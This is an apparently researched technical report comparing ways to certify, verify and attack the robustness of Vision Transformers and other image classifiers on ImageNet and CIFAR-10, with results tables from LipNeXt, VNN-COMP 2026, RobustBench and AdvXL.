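| 64 million | 40.5% / 22.9% | 30.7% / 22.4% |
| 128 million | 43.5% / 24.5% | 43.5% / 24.7% |
| 256 million | 45.8% / 26.2% | 45.8% / 26.2% |
| 512 million | 48.5% / 28.2% | 47.0% / 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 51.7% / 30.0% | 47.5% / 26.8% |

Each doubling of the parameters through extra width added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth seems to stop helping at 64 blocks, but that result is uncertain. The network with 128 blocks and width 2,048 has a certified accuracy of 26.8% in these experiments but 28.9% in a separate comparison of billion-parameter networks. Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is larger than the gain from a typical doubling.

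Despite these steady gains, larger networks may not close the gap with smoothing. At 1.8 points per doubling, LipNeXt would need about 18 more doublings, or more than 200,000 times as many parameters, to reach smoothing's 54.3%. On all 1,000 classes, the last doubling added only 1.3 points at ε = 1 and 0.9 points at ε = 36/255. Clean accuracy also grew faster than certified accuracy as the 400-class networks became wider, increasing the difference from 17.6 to 21.7 points.

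More data may help more than more parameters. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Adding generated images to the training data raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet by 3.1 points without making the model larger. LipNeXt started to overfit on small datasets. When Hu and colleagues quadrupled its parameters on CIFAR-10 without extra data, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at radius 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They did not train LipNeXt with generated images on ImageNet, and they leave training on large image–text collections for later work.

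### What the proof assumes about the arithmetic

The certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Suppose that rounding let every matrix multiplication in LipNeXt stretch vectors by 0.1%. A network with 32 blocks and three multiplications in each would then have a Lipschitz constant of about 1.001⁹⁶ ≈ 1.10 instead of 1, so the true safe radius could be 9% smaller than the certified one. Brau and colleagues raise this concern about LipNeXt because it uses low-precision arithmetic to reduce the computation needed to keep its matrices orthogonal.

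Such errors have already produced false certificates in related software. Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo, the certification method on which LiResNet builds. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. LiResNet also estimates its layers' constants with an iterative method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large. LipNeXt does not need this estimate.

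### No certificate for an existing ViT

LipNeXt's certificate doesn't transfer to a pre-trained ViT, because the proof depends on the constants of LipNeXt's own layers, and a standard ViT contains attention and normalization layers without a useful bound. Dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz, but it also divides the margins by the same number, so the certified radius stays as small as before. Replacing the attention layers produces a different network that needs retraining. The detector of attacked images in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* has the same limitation, because it relies on an estimated constant for pre-trained models.

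Smoothing works with a pre-trained ViT because the noise creates a Lipschitz bound. If p is a label's probability under noise, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any network. LipNeXt instead has to build its bound into every layer.

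## Verifying a trained Vision Transformer by bound propagation

Neural network verifiers take a trained network as it is and try to certify its prediction for one image at a time. LipNeXt, by contrast, needs a Lipschitz bound in every layer, and smoothing certifies a vote over noisy copies of the image instead of the network's own prediction. Developers have compared their verifiers since 2020 at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on benchmarks that include two small Vision Transformers.

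### The two networks and the task

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patch width | 16 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 59.8% | 62.2% |

The two networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their developers trained them mainly on images altered by PGD, since verifiers can prove almost nothing about an ordinarily trained network unless the radius is tiny. They also replaced the usual normalization layers with batch normalization, which in a trained network only multiplies each feature by a constant and adds another.

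Each of the 200 tasks consists of one CIFAR-10 image and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, so each of the image's 3,072 values may change by up to one grey level. The verifier has 100 seconds to prove that the prediction holds, find a perturbed image that changes it, or give up. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed this benchmark. Their tool won the competition in 2026 and, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, also in 2025. The benchmark excludes images that a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts could break and images that a basic verifier could easily prove robust, so the share of tasks solved is not a certified accuracy.

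### Enclosing a function between two lines

To prove a prediction, a verifier needs a lower limit on the margin between the predicted class and each other class, over all permitted images. If every limit is positive, the prediction holds. Interval bounds give such limits but ignore that neurons share inputs. CROWN, a method from 2018, instead bounds each neuron by linear functions of the layer before it. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe how it works backwards from the output:

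1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last layer's values.
2. Replace each value by a linear function of the layer before. Where the layer is nonlinear, use a line below it if the value's coefficient is positive and a line above it if the coefficient is negative.
3. Repeat until only pixel values remain, which gives margin ≥ a·x + c.
4. Take the lowest value of the right-hand side within the radius, which is a·x₀ − ε‖a‖₁ + c, where x₀ is the original image and ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

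In the earlier example, the network subtracted ReLU(a + b) from ReLU(2a − b), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Interval bounds gave a range from −0.4 to 0.6. Both neurons always have positive inputs, so ReLU changes nothing and the linear method simplifies the output to a − 2b. This equals 0.1 at the centre and varies by at most 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 in either direction, so the method finds the exact range, −0.2 to 0.4.

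The result is looser if a neuron's input z can have either sign. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the two lines are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the function's two endpoints. For the lower line, α,β-CROWN adjusts α by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible.

### Splitting the cases that remain

Even the best lines can leave a true property unproved. Suppose that a network has one input z between −1 and 1, and its margin is

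0.6 + ReLU(z) − ReLU(z + 0.5)

The true minimum is 0.1. The best available linear bounds are 0.75z below the first ReLU and 0.75(z + 1) above the second. They give a lower bound of 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, which is too low to prove that the minimum is positive.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem and recomputes the bounds on each part. If z is at least 0, both ReLUs are linear and the margin is exactly 0.1. If z is at most 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 0.5(z + 1), so the margin is at least 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

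In a larger network, the verifier splits the range of one neuron at a time, discards every part it can prove, and continues until nothing remains or time runs out. Each split can double the number of parts, so 30 neurons whose inputs can have either sign give up to about a billion combinations. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Better bounds can rule out many combinations at once, but they cannot remove this worst case.

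### Why attention is harder than ReLU

A ReLU has one input, and splitting that input's range at 0 makes the function exactly linear on each side. Attention instead multiplies two uncertain quantities. The score between two patches is a sum of products that pair a factor from one patch with a factor from the other, and both factors change with the image.

Take a product xy with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.2 and 0.4. Since x − 0.4 and y − 0.2 cannot be negative, neither can their product, and multiplying it out gives a lower bound. The other three combinations of endpoints work the same way:

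- xy ≥ 0.2x + 0.4y − 0.08
- xy ≥ 0.4x + 0.6y − 0.24
- xy ≤ 0.4x + 0.4y − 0.16
- xy ≤ 0.2x + 0.6y − 0.12

These bounds are planes instead of lines because there are two inputs. At the centre, where xy = 0.15, both lower planes give 0.14 and both upper planes give 0.16. The gap of 0.02 is half the product of the two interval widths, so it quadruples if both widths double. Splitting the range of x in half only halves the gap, and the product remains nonlinear after any number of splits.

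*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), an earlier paper by Zhouxing Shi and other colleagues, derived these planes and showed that they are the tightest for a single product. The two planes in each pair are equally tight, but the choice between them can affect the bounds later in the network. If the next layer subtracts 0.3x, the result is x(y − 0.3), which is at most 0.06. The first upper plane gives a bound of 0.06, and the second gives 0.08. Shi and colleagues therefore use a weighted average of the two planes, which is also a valid bound, and tune the weight to improve the final bound.

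The scores then pass through softmax, whose exponentials become harder to bound tightly as their input range widens. For inputs from 0 to 1, the upper bound given by the line joining the endpoints is 13% too high at the midpoint, but for inputs from 0 to 4 it is almost four times the true value. Attention then multiplies the resulting weights by another set of uncertain values, which carries the errors from the scores and the softmax into a second round of multiplication.

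Attention's quadratic scaling adds to the problem. An image with 196 patches has about 150 times as many pairs of patches as one with 16. In a standard ViT-Base, computing the attention scores in one layer takes about 197² × 768, or 30 million, products.

### What branching adds for Transformers

Earlier branch-and-bound methods mostly split ReLUs. Shi and colleagues extended the approach to products, exponentials and other functions in a method called GenBaB, now part of α,β-CROWN. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each split would improve the final bound, using linear bounds stored from the first attempt. It then takes the split point from a precomputed table of the points that give the tightest enclosures. Computing the table takes about 12 minutes for a ViT and is done only once per network.

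They tested it on four ViTs trained on CIFAR-10, again with a radius of 1/255. They left out images whose robustness was easy to prove and images that an attack could break. The time limit was 300 seconds per image on one GPU. DeepT is an earlier verifier built for Transformers.

| Network | Images tested | DeepT | α,β-CROWN, no branching | Branching on ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
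| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Nearly all of the large gain from branching comes from splitting the ReLUs in these Transformers. Also splitting the products and exponentials added only one or two verified images per network. The general method matters far more for networks with no ReLUs. On a small network with sine activations, for example, it raised the number of proofs from 4 to 60 out of 100.

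Bound propagation can leave many images undecided even when a network has a single attention layer. On the largest of three self-attention networks for handwritten digits, GenBaB proved 232 of 500 images robust at a perturbation radius of 0.02. An attack succeeded on another 18, which left half of the images undecided.

### The 2026 results

| Tool | Predictions proved, of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
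| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

No tool found a counterexample. ACT's perfect result is hard to believe. On a benchmark of ordinary fully connected ReLU networks, which are much easier to bound than attention, ACT proved 2 properties and the leading tools proved 25. On another benchmark, which had 50 properties known to be true, ACT proved one.

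The competition could not catch false proofs on the ViT benchmark. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images with known counterexamples. A program that answered "holds" every time without examining the network would have got the same score as ACT. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also did not compete on SoundnessBench, a separate benchmark that uses hidden counterexamples to expose such verifiers. Until someone independently checks ACT's proofs, 123 of 200 is the more credible record.

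### How far this is from models in use

ViT-Base has over 1,100 times as many parameters as the larger of the competition's two ViTs, and DINOv3-7B has about 88,000 times as many. Parameter count is only one obstacle, however. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, a convolutional ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, for perturbations ranging from one pixel to the whole image. It also settled 20 of 21 tasks on a set of image generators, some with Vision Transformers. These networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, so a verifier has far fewer uncertain quantities to track.

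Convolutional networks also do better on small images. One network trained for certification classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% at a radius of 2/255, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The competition's ViTs have clean accuracies of about 60%, below the convolutional network's certified accuracy, and their tasks use half the radius. Anyone who needs a deterministic proof for a small image classifier currently has little reason to choose a Transformer.

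### Guarantees for random perturbations

One way to handle larger networks is to prove less. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, study YOLO, a family of convolutional networks that draw boxes around objects. For inputs of 640 by 640 pixels, they say that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory. They instead aim to show that

P(the object is still detected after a random perturbation) ≥ 1 − α

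with confidence of at least 1 − β. This is called probably approximately correct, or PAC, verification. Their method runs the detector on random perturbations and builds a region around the outputs. It then checks that YOLO's final step, which chooses among overlapping boxes, would keep the object for every output in that region. If the check fails, the method looks for parts of the region that the network seems unable to reach, removes them and tries again.

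The number of samples needed to build the region does not depend on the size of the network:

N ≥ 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α

For α = 1% and β = 0.1%, that is about 2,444 samples. A ViT could be tested the same way, because the first step uses only the network's outputs.

A PAC guarantee suits sensor noise but is weak evidence of robustness to attackers. Suppose that a linear classifier gives all 150,528 values of an image weights of equal size, and that each value changes independently and uniformly at random within ±ε. The random changes mostly cancel out, but an attacker who chooses the direction of every change can shift the output by √(3 × 150,528) = 672 times the standard deviation of the random effect. If the margin is ten standard deviations, random perturbations will practically never change the prediction, so the classifier easily passes a PAC test. Yet an attacker can change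 the prediction using only 1.5% of the permitted radius.

The method of Liu and colleagues relies on random samples, as randomized smoothing does. Unlike smoothing, it leaves the network unchanged, but it does not cover every perturbation within the radius. The two kinds of guarantee are easy to confuse, and the competition's scoring rules do not distinguish proofs from probabilistic results. NNV and n2v, two of the competition's tools, include methods that offer only probabilistic guarantees.

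### When the computer rounds

Most verifiers' proofs, like LipNeXt's certificates, assume exact arithmetic. But in the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore compute different logits from the same image, and a prediction with a tiny proven margin may still change.

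Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that were outside the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another found a "valid" counterexample just outside the limits. In 2026, the organisers required the perturbed image to lie exactly within the limits and ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the same software. If the network's output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise a competing proof. This rule is sensible for a contest, but Ladner and colleagues concede that in borderline cases it gives no answer independent of the software and hardware.

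False proofs can also come from ordinary programming errors. Shi and colleagues cite a published result in which the verifier Marabou proved 96 of 100 predictions of a small sigmoid network. Their attack broke eight of the 100, so at least four of the proofs must be wrong. They do not identify the cause. On SoundnessBench in 2026, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN one, for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Vibecheck received none, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months. This good test record does not prove that the program is correct.

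A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To cover the deployed network, it must also allow for rounding in each of the network's operations. PyRAT can use a GPU to handle large networks, but its developers claim floating-point soundness only on CPUs. Verifiers could address rounding errors more thoroughly by outputting proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. The organisers describe this as a long-term goal.

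Smoothing has a related problem, because its theorem assumes exactly Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

Such details matter most where a regulator has to approve the system. Collins Aerospace, which wrote a report on formal methods with the European aviation regulator, contributed a competition benchmark on predicting how long aircraft components will last. The company considers checking the robustness of trained networks a crucial step in showing that they have no unintended functions. The benchmark's three networks have at most 262,000 parameters and no attention layers, and seven tools settled all 62 tasks.

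## Benchmark, attacked and certified accuracy on ImageNet compared

Much of the evidence about the robustness of large Vision Transformers comes from attacking them, because verifiers can't yet handle these models. Researchers compare the results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard with a downloadable collection of models. In the *RobustBench* paper, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that it was often unclear which of the 3,000 papers on the subject described defences that worked and which had overestimated their robustness. On the leaderboard's ImageNet list, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 4/255, or four grey levels. The top-ranked network classifies 59.7% of the attacked images correctly.

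### The four attacks in AutoAttack

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with the usual training loss is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss aims at one wrong class at a time, using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.
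- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, instead of the highest loss within the radius.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square regions of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake.

An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly after all four attacks. In an example from Croce and colleagues' user guide, a network classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. Ordinary PGD left 29 correct. The first APGD attack left 27 and the second reduced that to 26, so attacked accuracy fell from 58% to 52% for the same network. Each additional attack can lower the figure but not raise it, so the figure remains an upper bound on true robustness.

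### Defences that only mislead the attacker

A gradient attack can fail on a network that isn't robust. For example, a photograph might have logits of 9 for cat, 5 for dog and 1 for horse. The dog probability is about 1.8%, and the attacker can use the gradient of the loss to find pixel changes that would raise it. If all the logits are multiplied by 30, every image keeps its label, so the same perturbations still fool the network. But the dog probability is now about e⁻¹²⁰, or 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is also zero, so PGD stays where it started and the tester counts the image as robust.

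The DLR loss avoids this problem. In its basic form, it divides the lead of the correct class over the best wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = −(z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z_highest − z_third)

The ratio is −(9 − 5)/(9 − 1) = −0.5 before the multiplication and −(270 − 150)/(270 − 30) = −0.5 after it, so the attacker can still use the gradient.

Some defences hide the gradient in other ways, for example by rounding values or adding randomness. AutoAttack may miss the weaknesses of such defences, so Croce and colleagues admit only models that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and solve no optimisation problem while classifying. The ban on randomness excludes smoothed classifiers, which they acknowledge can have real guarantees.

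Early results show that developers could badly overestimate how robust their defences were. *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a version of the RobustBench leaderboard from about 2020, lists four published CIFAR-10 defences with accuracies between 89% and 94% on clean images, but between 0% and 1.35% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. The defence MeanSparse modifies a trained network by replacing feature values close to their mean with the mean itself. This makes the network's response flat in places, which could hinder gradient-based attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet for a Swin-L with MeanSparse. Croce and colleagues list the same model at 58.9%, probably because someone later found a stronger attack. Their list gives 59.6% for an adversarially trained Swin-L without MeanSparse. If MeanSparse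 was applied to this network, the apparent gain of 2.5 points came entirely from the weaker attack.

### Adversarial training on a billion images

Adversarial training trains a network on perturbed images. It needs a lot of computation because an attack with k steps runs the network forwards and backwards k times before each ordinary training step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made it feasible for a billion-parameter ViT in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their method, AdvXL, saves computation by starting with small images and weak attacks.

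The largest model, a ViT-g/14, first trained on 5.12 billion image samples, each shrunk to 84×84 pixels and attacked with two steps. An image that size has 36 patches, compared with 256 at 224×224. The model then trained on 38.4 million samples at 224×224 and 6.4 million at 336×336, with three attack steps. In a smaller experiment with a ViT-B/16, the short stage at full size raised attacked accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage doubled its computation without improving the result.

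Most of the training images came from DataComp-1B, a web collection of about 1.3 billion images with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore trains the image encoder to match each image with its caption after an attack has perturbed the image to break the match. The text encoder comes from an existing CLIP-style model and does not change during training.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet without an attack and after a 20-step PGD attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

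| Model | Training data | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | With ImageNet-21k | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | With ImageNet-21k | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | With LAION-400M, a web collection | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | With DataComp-1B | 83.3% | 68.2% |

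Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H did not improve robustness with ImageNet alone, but it added 2.2 points with ImageNet-21k. Models trained on the larger datasets were also trained for longer, which accounts for part of the datasets' benefit. When Wang and colleagues switched the ViT-L to ImageNet-21k without training it for longer, attacked accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

The ViT-g/14 reached 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous best. Its training took about 16 times as much computation. Although it had trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, it kept 70.4% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2 and 46.7% at an ℓ1 radius of 75. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so a radius of 75 lets an attacker turn 25 black pixels white.

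AdvXL's 71.0% still appears to be the highest published result on this test. *RobustBench* does not list AdvXL, and its newest ImageNet entries date from 2024, so its top ImageNet entry is about 11 points lower. In June 2026, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* still included AdvXL models in its comparison of robust image encoders.

Papers on robustness seldom report the accuracy of the same network after ordinary training, so readers can't tell how much the defence lowers accuracy. Bunzel added this baseline for 30 ImageNet models from RobustBench. The robust models' clean accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than the baseline, ranging from 20.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher. The real drop may be larger, because many baselines use original training recipes that developers have since improved.

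### The ImageNet results side by side

CoCa, an image–text model published in 2022, has the highest ordinary accuracy in Bunzel's comparison, at 91.0%. Bunzel's tables count it among models without extra training data, which must be an error in the underlying leaderboard because CoCa trains on captions and ImageNet has none. This section's table compares CoCa with the main attacked and certified results. Smoothing, LipNeXt and PatchCleanser are the certified methods described earlier.

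| Model | Threat model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Test images | Extra data | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa | None | 91.0% | Not tested | 50,000 | Yes | One prediction |
| Swin-L, adversarial training | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.9% | 59.6%, attacked | 5,000 | No | One prediction |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0%, attacked | 5,000 | Yes | One prediction |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | ℓ2, 2.0 | 83.9% | 70.4%, attacked | 5,000 | Yes | One prediction |
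| BEiT-Large, smoothed with DiffSmooth | ℓ2, 1.0 | 79.2% | 63.2%, certified | 1,000 | Yes | Minutes |
| BEiT-Large, smoothed with a diffusion model | ℓ2, 2.0 | 60.0% | 29.5%, certified | 1,000 | Yes | Minutes |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ℓ2, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2%, certified | 50,000 | No | One prediction |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ℓ2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4%, certified | 50,000 | No | One prediction |
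| PatchCleanser with ViT-B/16 | One square, 2% of the image | 83.9% | 62.1%, certified | 50,000 | Yes | 666 predictions |

Swin-L and AdvXL faced the same attacks at the same radius, so their results are directly comparable. DiffSmooth and LipNeXt at radius 1.0 are also comparable, although smoothing's certificates hold only with 99.9% confidence per image and BEiT-Large had extra training data. PatchCleanser's figure can't be compared with the others because no other row in the table covers patch attacks.

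At an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, AdvXL's 70.4% accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, which could be as low as 0% because the model has no certificates. The smoothed BEiT-Large's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy of 29.5% and its accuracy without an attack, 60.0%. AdvXL is probably more robust, since AutoAttack is a strong test, but the two ranges overlap and nobody has proved it.

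The effect of a given ℓ2 radius can depend on image size. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 change of 2 moves each colour value by 1.3 grey levels in a 224×224 image, but by only 0.9 in a 336×336 image, the size used in AdvXL's last training stage. In Wang and colleagues' results for a ConvNeXt-L at both sizes, attacked accuracy rose with the larger images from 57.7% to 59.4% for ℓ∞ and from 47.0% to 56.2% for ℓ2. Some of AdvXL's lead at radius 2.0 may therefore come from its image size.

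### Where the missing accuracy goes

These robust accuracies are lower than CoCa's 91.0% for three reasons. The defence lowers clean accuracy, attacks succeed on some of the images the defended model classifies correctly, and the proof fails on others that are in fact robust. The gap between the defended model's clean and certified accuracy combines the last two losses, so a loose proof can account for at most that gap.

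| Defence | Clean accuracy without it | Clean accuracy with it | Certified accuracy | Lost on clean images | Most that a loose proof can explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 88.6% | 82.8% | 71.1% | 5.8 points | 11.7 points |
| Smoothing, σ = 1, ℓ2 radius 2.0 | 88.6% | 60.0% | 29.5% | 28.6 points | 30.5 points |
| PatchCleanser, 2% patch | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 0.9 points | 21.8 points |

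LipNeXt has no unconstrained version to compare it with, so this comparison uses CoCa. At a radius of 0.14, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 49.8 points below CoCa's clean accuracy. The difference in clean accuracy between the two models accounts for 34.0 of those points, so a perfect proof could recover at most the other 15.8. The 34.0 points, more than two thirds of the gap, come from LipNeXt's network and training, including its lack of extra data.

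The 40.9-point gap between AdvXL and the smoothed BEiT-Large at radius 2.0 can also be roughly broken down. Differences in clean accuracy account for 23.9 points. If the best attack on the smoothed classifier lowered its accuracy by 13.5 points, as AutoAttack did for AdvXL, the proof would account for the other 17.0. The proof's share is probably smaller, because BEiT-Large had no adversarial training and a real attack might lower its accuracy more. The classifier also seems to matter, since DiffSmooth's certified accuracy at this radius is 8 points higher with the same theorem.

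The choice of threat model can matter more than the proof or the training. AdvXL's attacked accuracy is 24.3 points lower under the ℓ1 attack than under the ℓ∞ attack on the same network. For smoothing with a diffusion model, raising the radius from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the best certified accuracy by 41.6 points. Both drops are much larger than the average 8.5-point drop in clean accuracy that Bunzel measured for adversarial training.

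### Accuracy on new photographs, drawings and corrupted images

Other test sets keep the known classes but change how the images look. ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs. ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch has line drawings. ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. ImageNet-A collects natural photographs that an older network misclassified.

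In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested ΔCLIP, an adversarially trained image–text model, on all of them. Like CLIP, it works zero-shot, without training on ImageNet's labels. The table compares it with OpenAI's original CLIP and with TeCoA, which is CLIP after a short period of adversarial training on ImageNet. The attacks have an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

| Test set | CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | TeCoA, attacked | ΔCLIP, attacked |
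|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 74.9% | 74.8% | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9% | 64.1% | 66.7% | 30.6% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 41.9% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0% | 54.2% | 68.3% | 34.3% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% | 39.6% | 63.3% | 13.1% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 19.8% | 46.1% | 3.0% | 21.6% |

The original CLIP's attacked accuracy was 0% on every set. TeCoA kept its clean accuracy on ImageNet but lost 32 points on ObjectNet, so a test on ImageNet alone would have missed most of the loss. ΔCLIP trained on attacked images from the start and did much better. It is larger than the CLIP in the table and trained on about three times as many images, yet its clean accuracy is 8 points lower on ObjectNet and 31 points lower on ImageNet-A. Wang and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe its robustness as coming with little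 or no loss in clean performance.

ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and compression to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports failure rates for many large models. For a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the rate rises from 7.1% at the mildest level to 50.1% at the most severe. For a CLIP-type ViT-H/14 trained on a much larger web collection, it rises from 6.4% to 39.3%. These rates probably count only images that the model classified correctly before corruption, since a good ViT-B/16 misclassifies about 15% of clean images.

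Adversarial training doesn't reliably help with such corruptions. *RobustBench* lists an ImageNet-C accuracy of 39.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 36.1% for a wider, adversarially trained network. The best model on that list, a DeiT ViT, reaches 67.6%. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all types of corruption on CIFAR-10.

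ImageNet-C is also a weaker test of unfamiliar conditions than it used to be, because web-scale training data contain many blurred and compressed photographs. LAION-C, a 2025 benchmark, uses six artificial distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web data.

No certificate covers ImageNet-R or ObjectNet, because their images, such as a cartoon of a dog, are not alterations of particular photographs. ImageNet-C does alter original photographs, but its changes are far too large. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, or 2.5 grey levels, has an ℓ2 norm of about 3.9 on a 224×224 image, while the largest radius smoothing certified in the ImageNet experiments was 3.2. Smoothing over brightness comes closest to covering one of ImageNet-C's corruptions.

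### What a robustness figure has to state

A report should give the clean accuracy of the exact system that was certified or attacked. For a smoothed classifier, this is the accuracy of the vote over noisy copies of the input, not of the base network, and the report should state the noise level and the number of copies.

The report should also use the same setting at every radius. AdvXL's accuracies for three norms come from one network, but an operator would need several models to get all the published figures for smoothing or LipNeXt.

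Abstention rates should be reported separately from accuracy. Suppose two smoothed classifiers each label 60 of 100 images correctly, but one abstains on 30 and mislabels 10, while the other abstains on 5 and mislabels 35. The first is much safer if a person can review the images it abstains on.

Showing that a new method improves robustness requires a matched control, because differences in the training recipe alone could change certified accuracy by several points. When Yan and colleagues added adversarial training to their noisy ViTs, they compared each model with one trained identically except for the attack. Small gains may also reflect sampling error, since a certified accuracy of 29.5% on 1,000 images has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points.

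If a defence has no certificate, its developers should test it with an attack designed for that defence as well as with AutoAttack. If a classifier adds random noise, for example, the attack should average the gradient over many draws of the noise, because the gradient from a single draw can point in a useless direction. Such an attack is also worth running on a certified model, because the difference between attacked and certified accuracy at the same radius is the most that a better proof could add to the certified accuracy.
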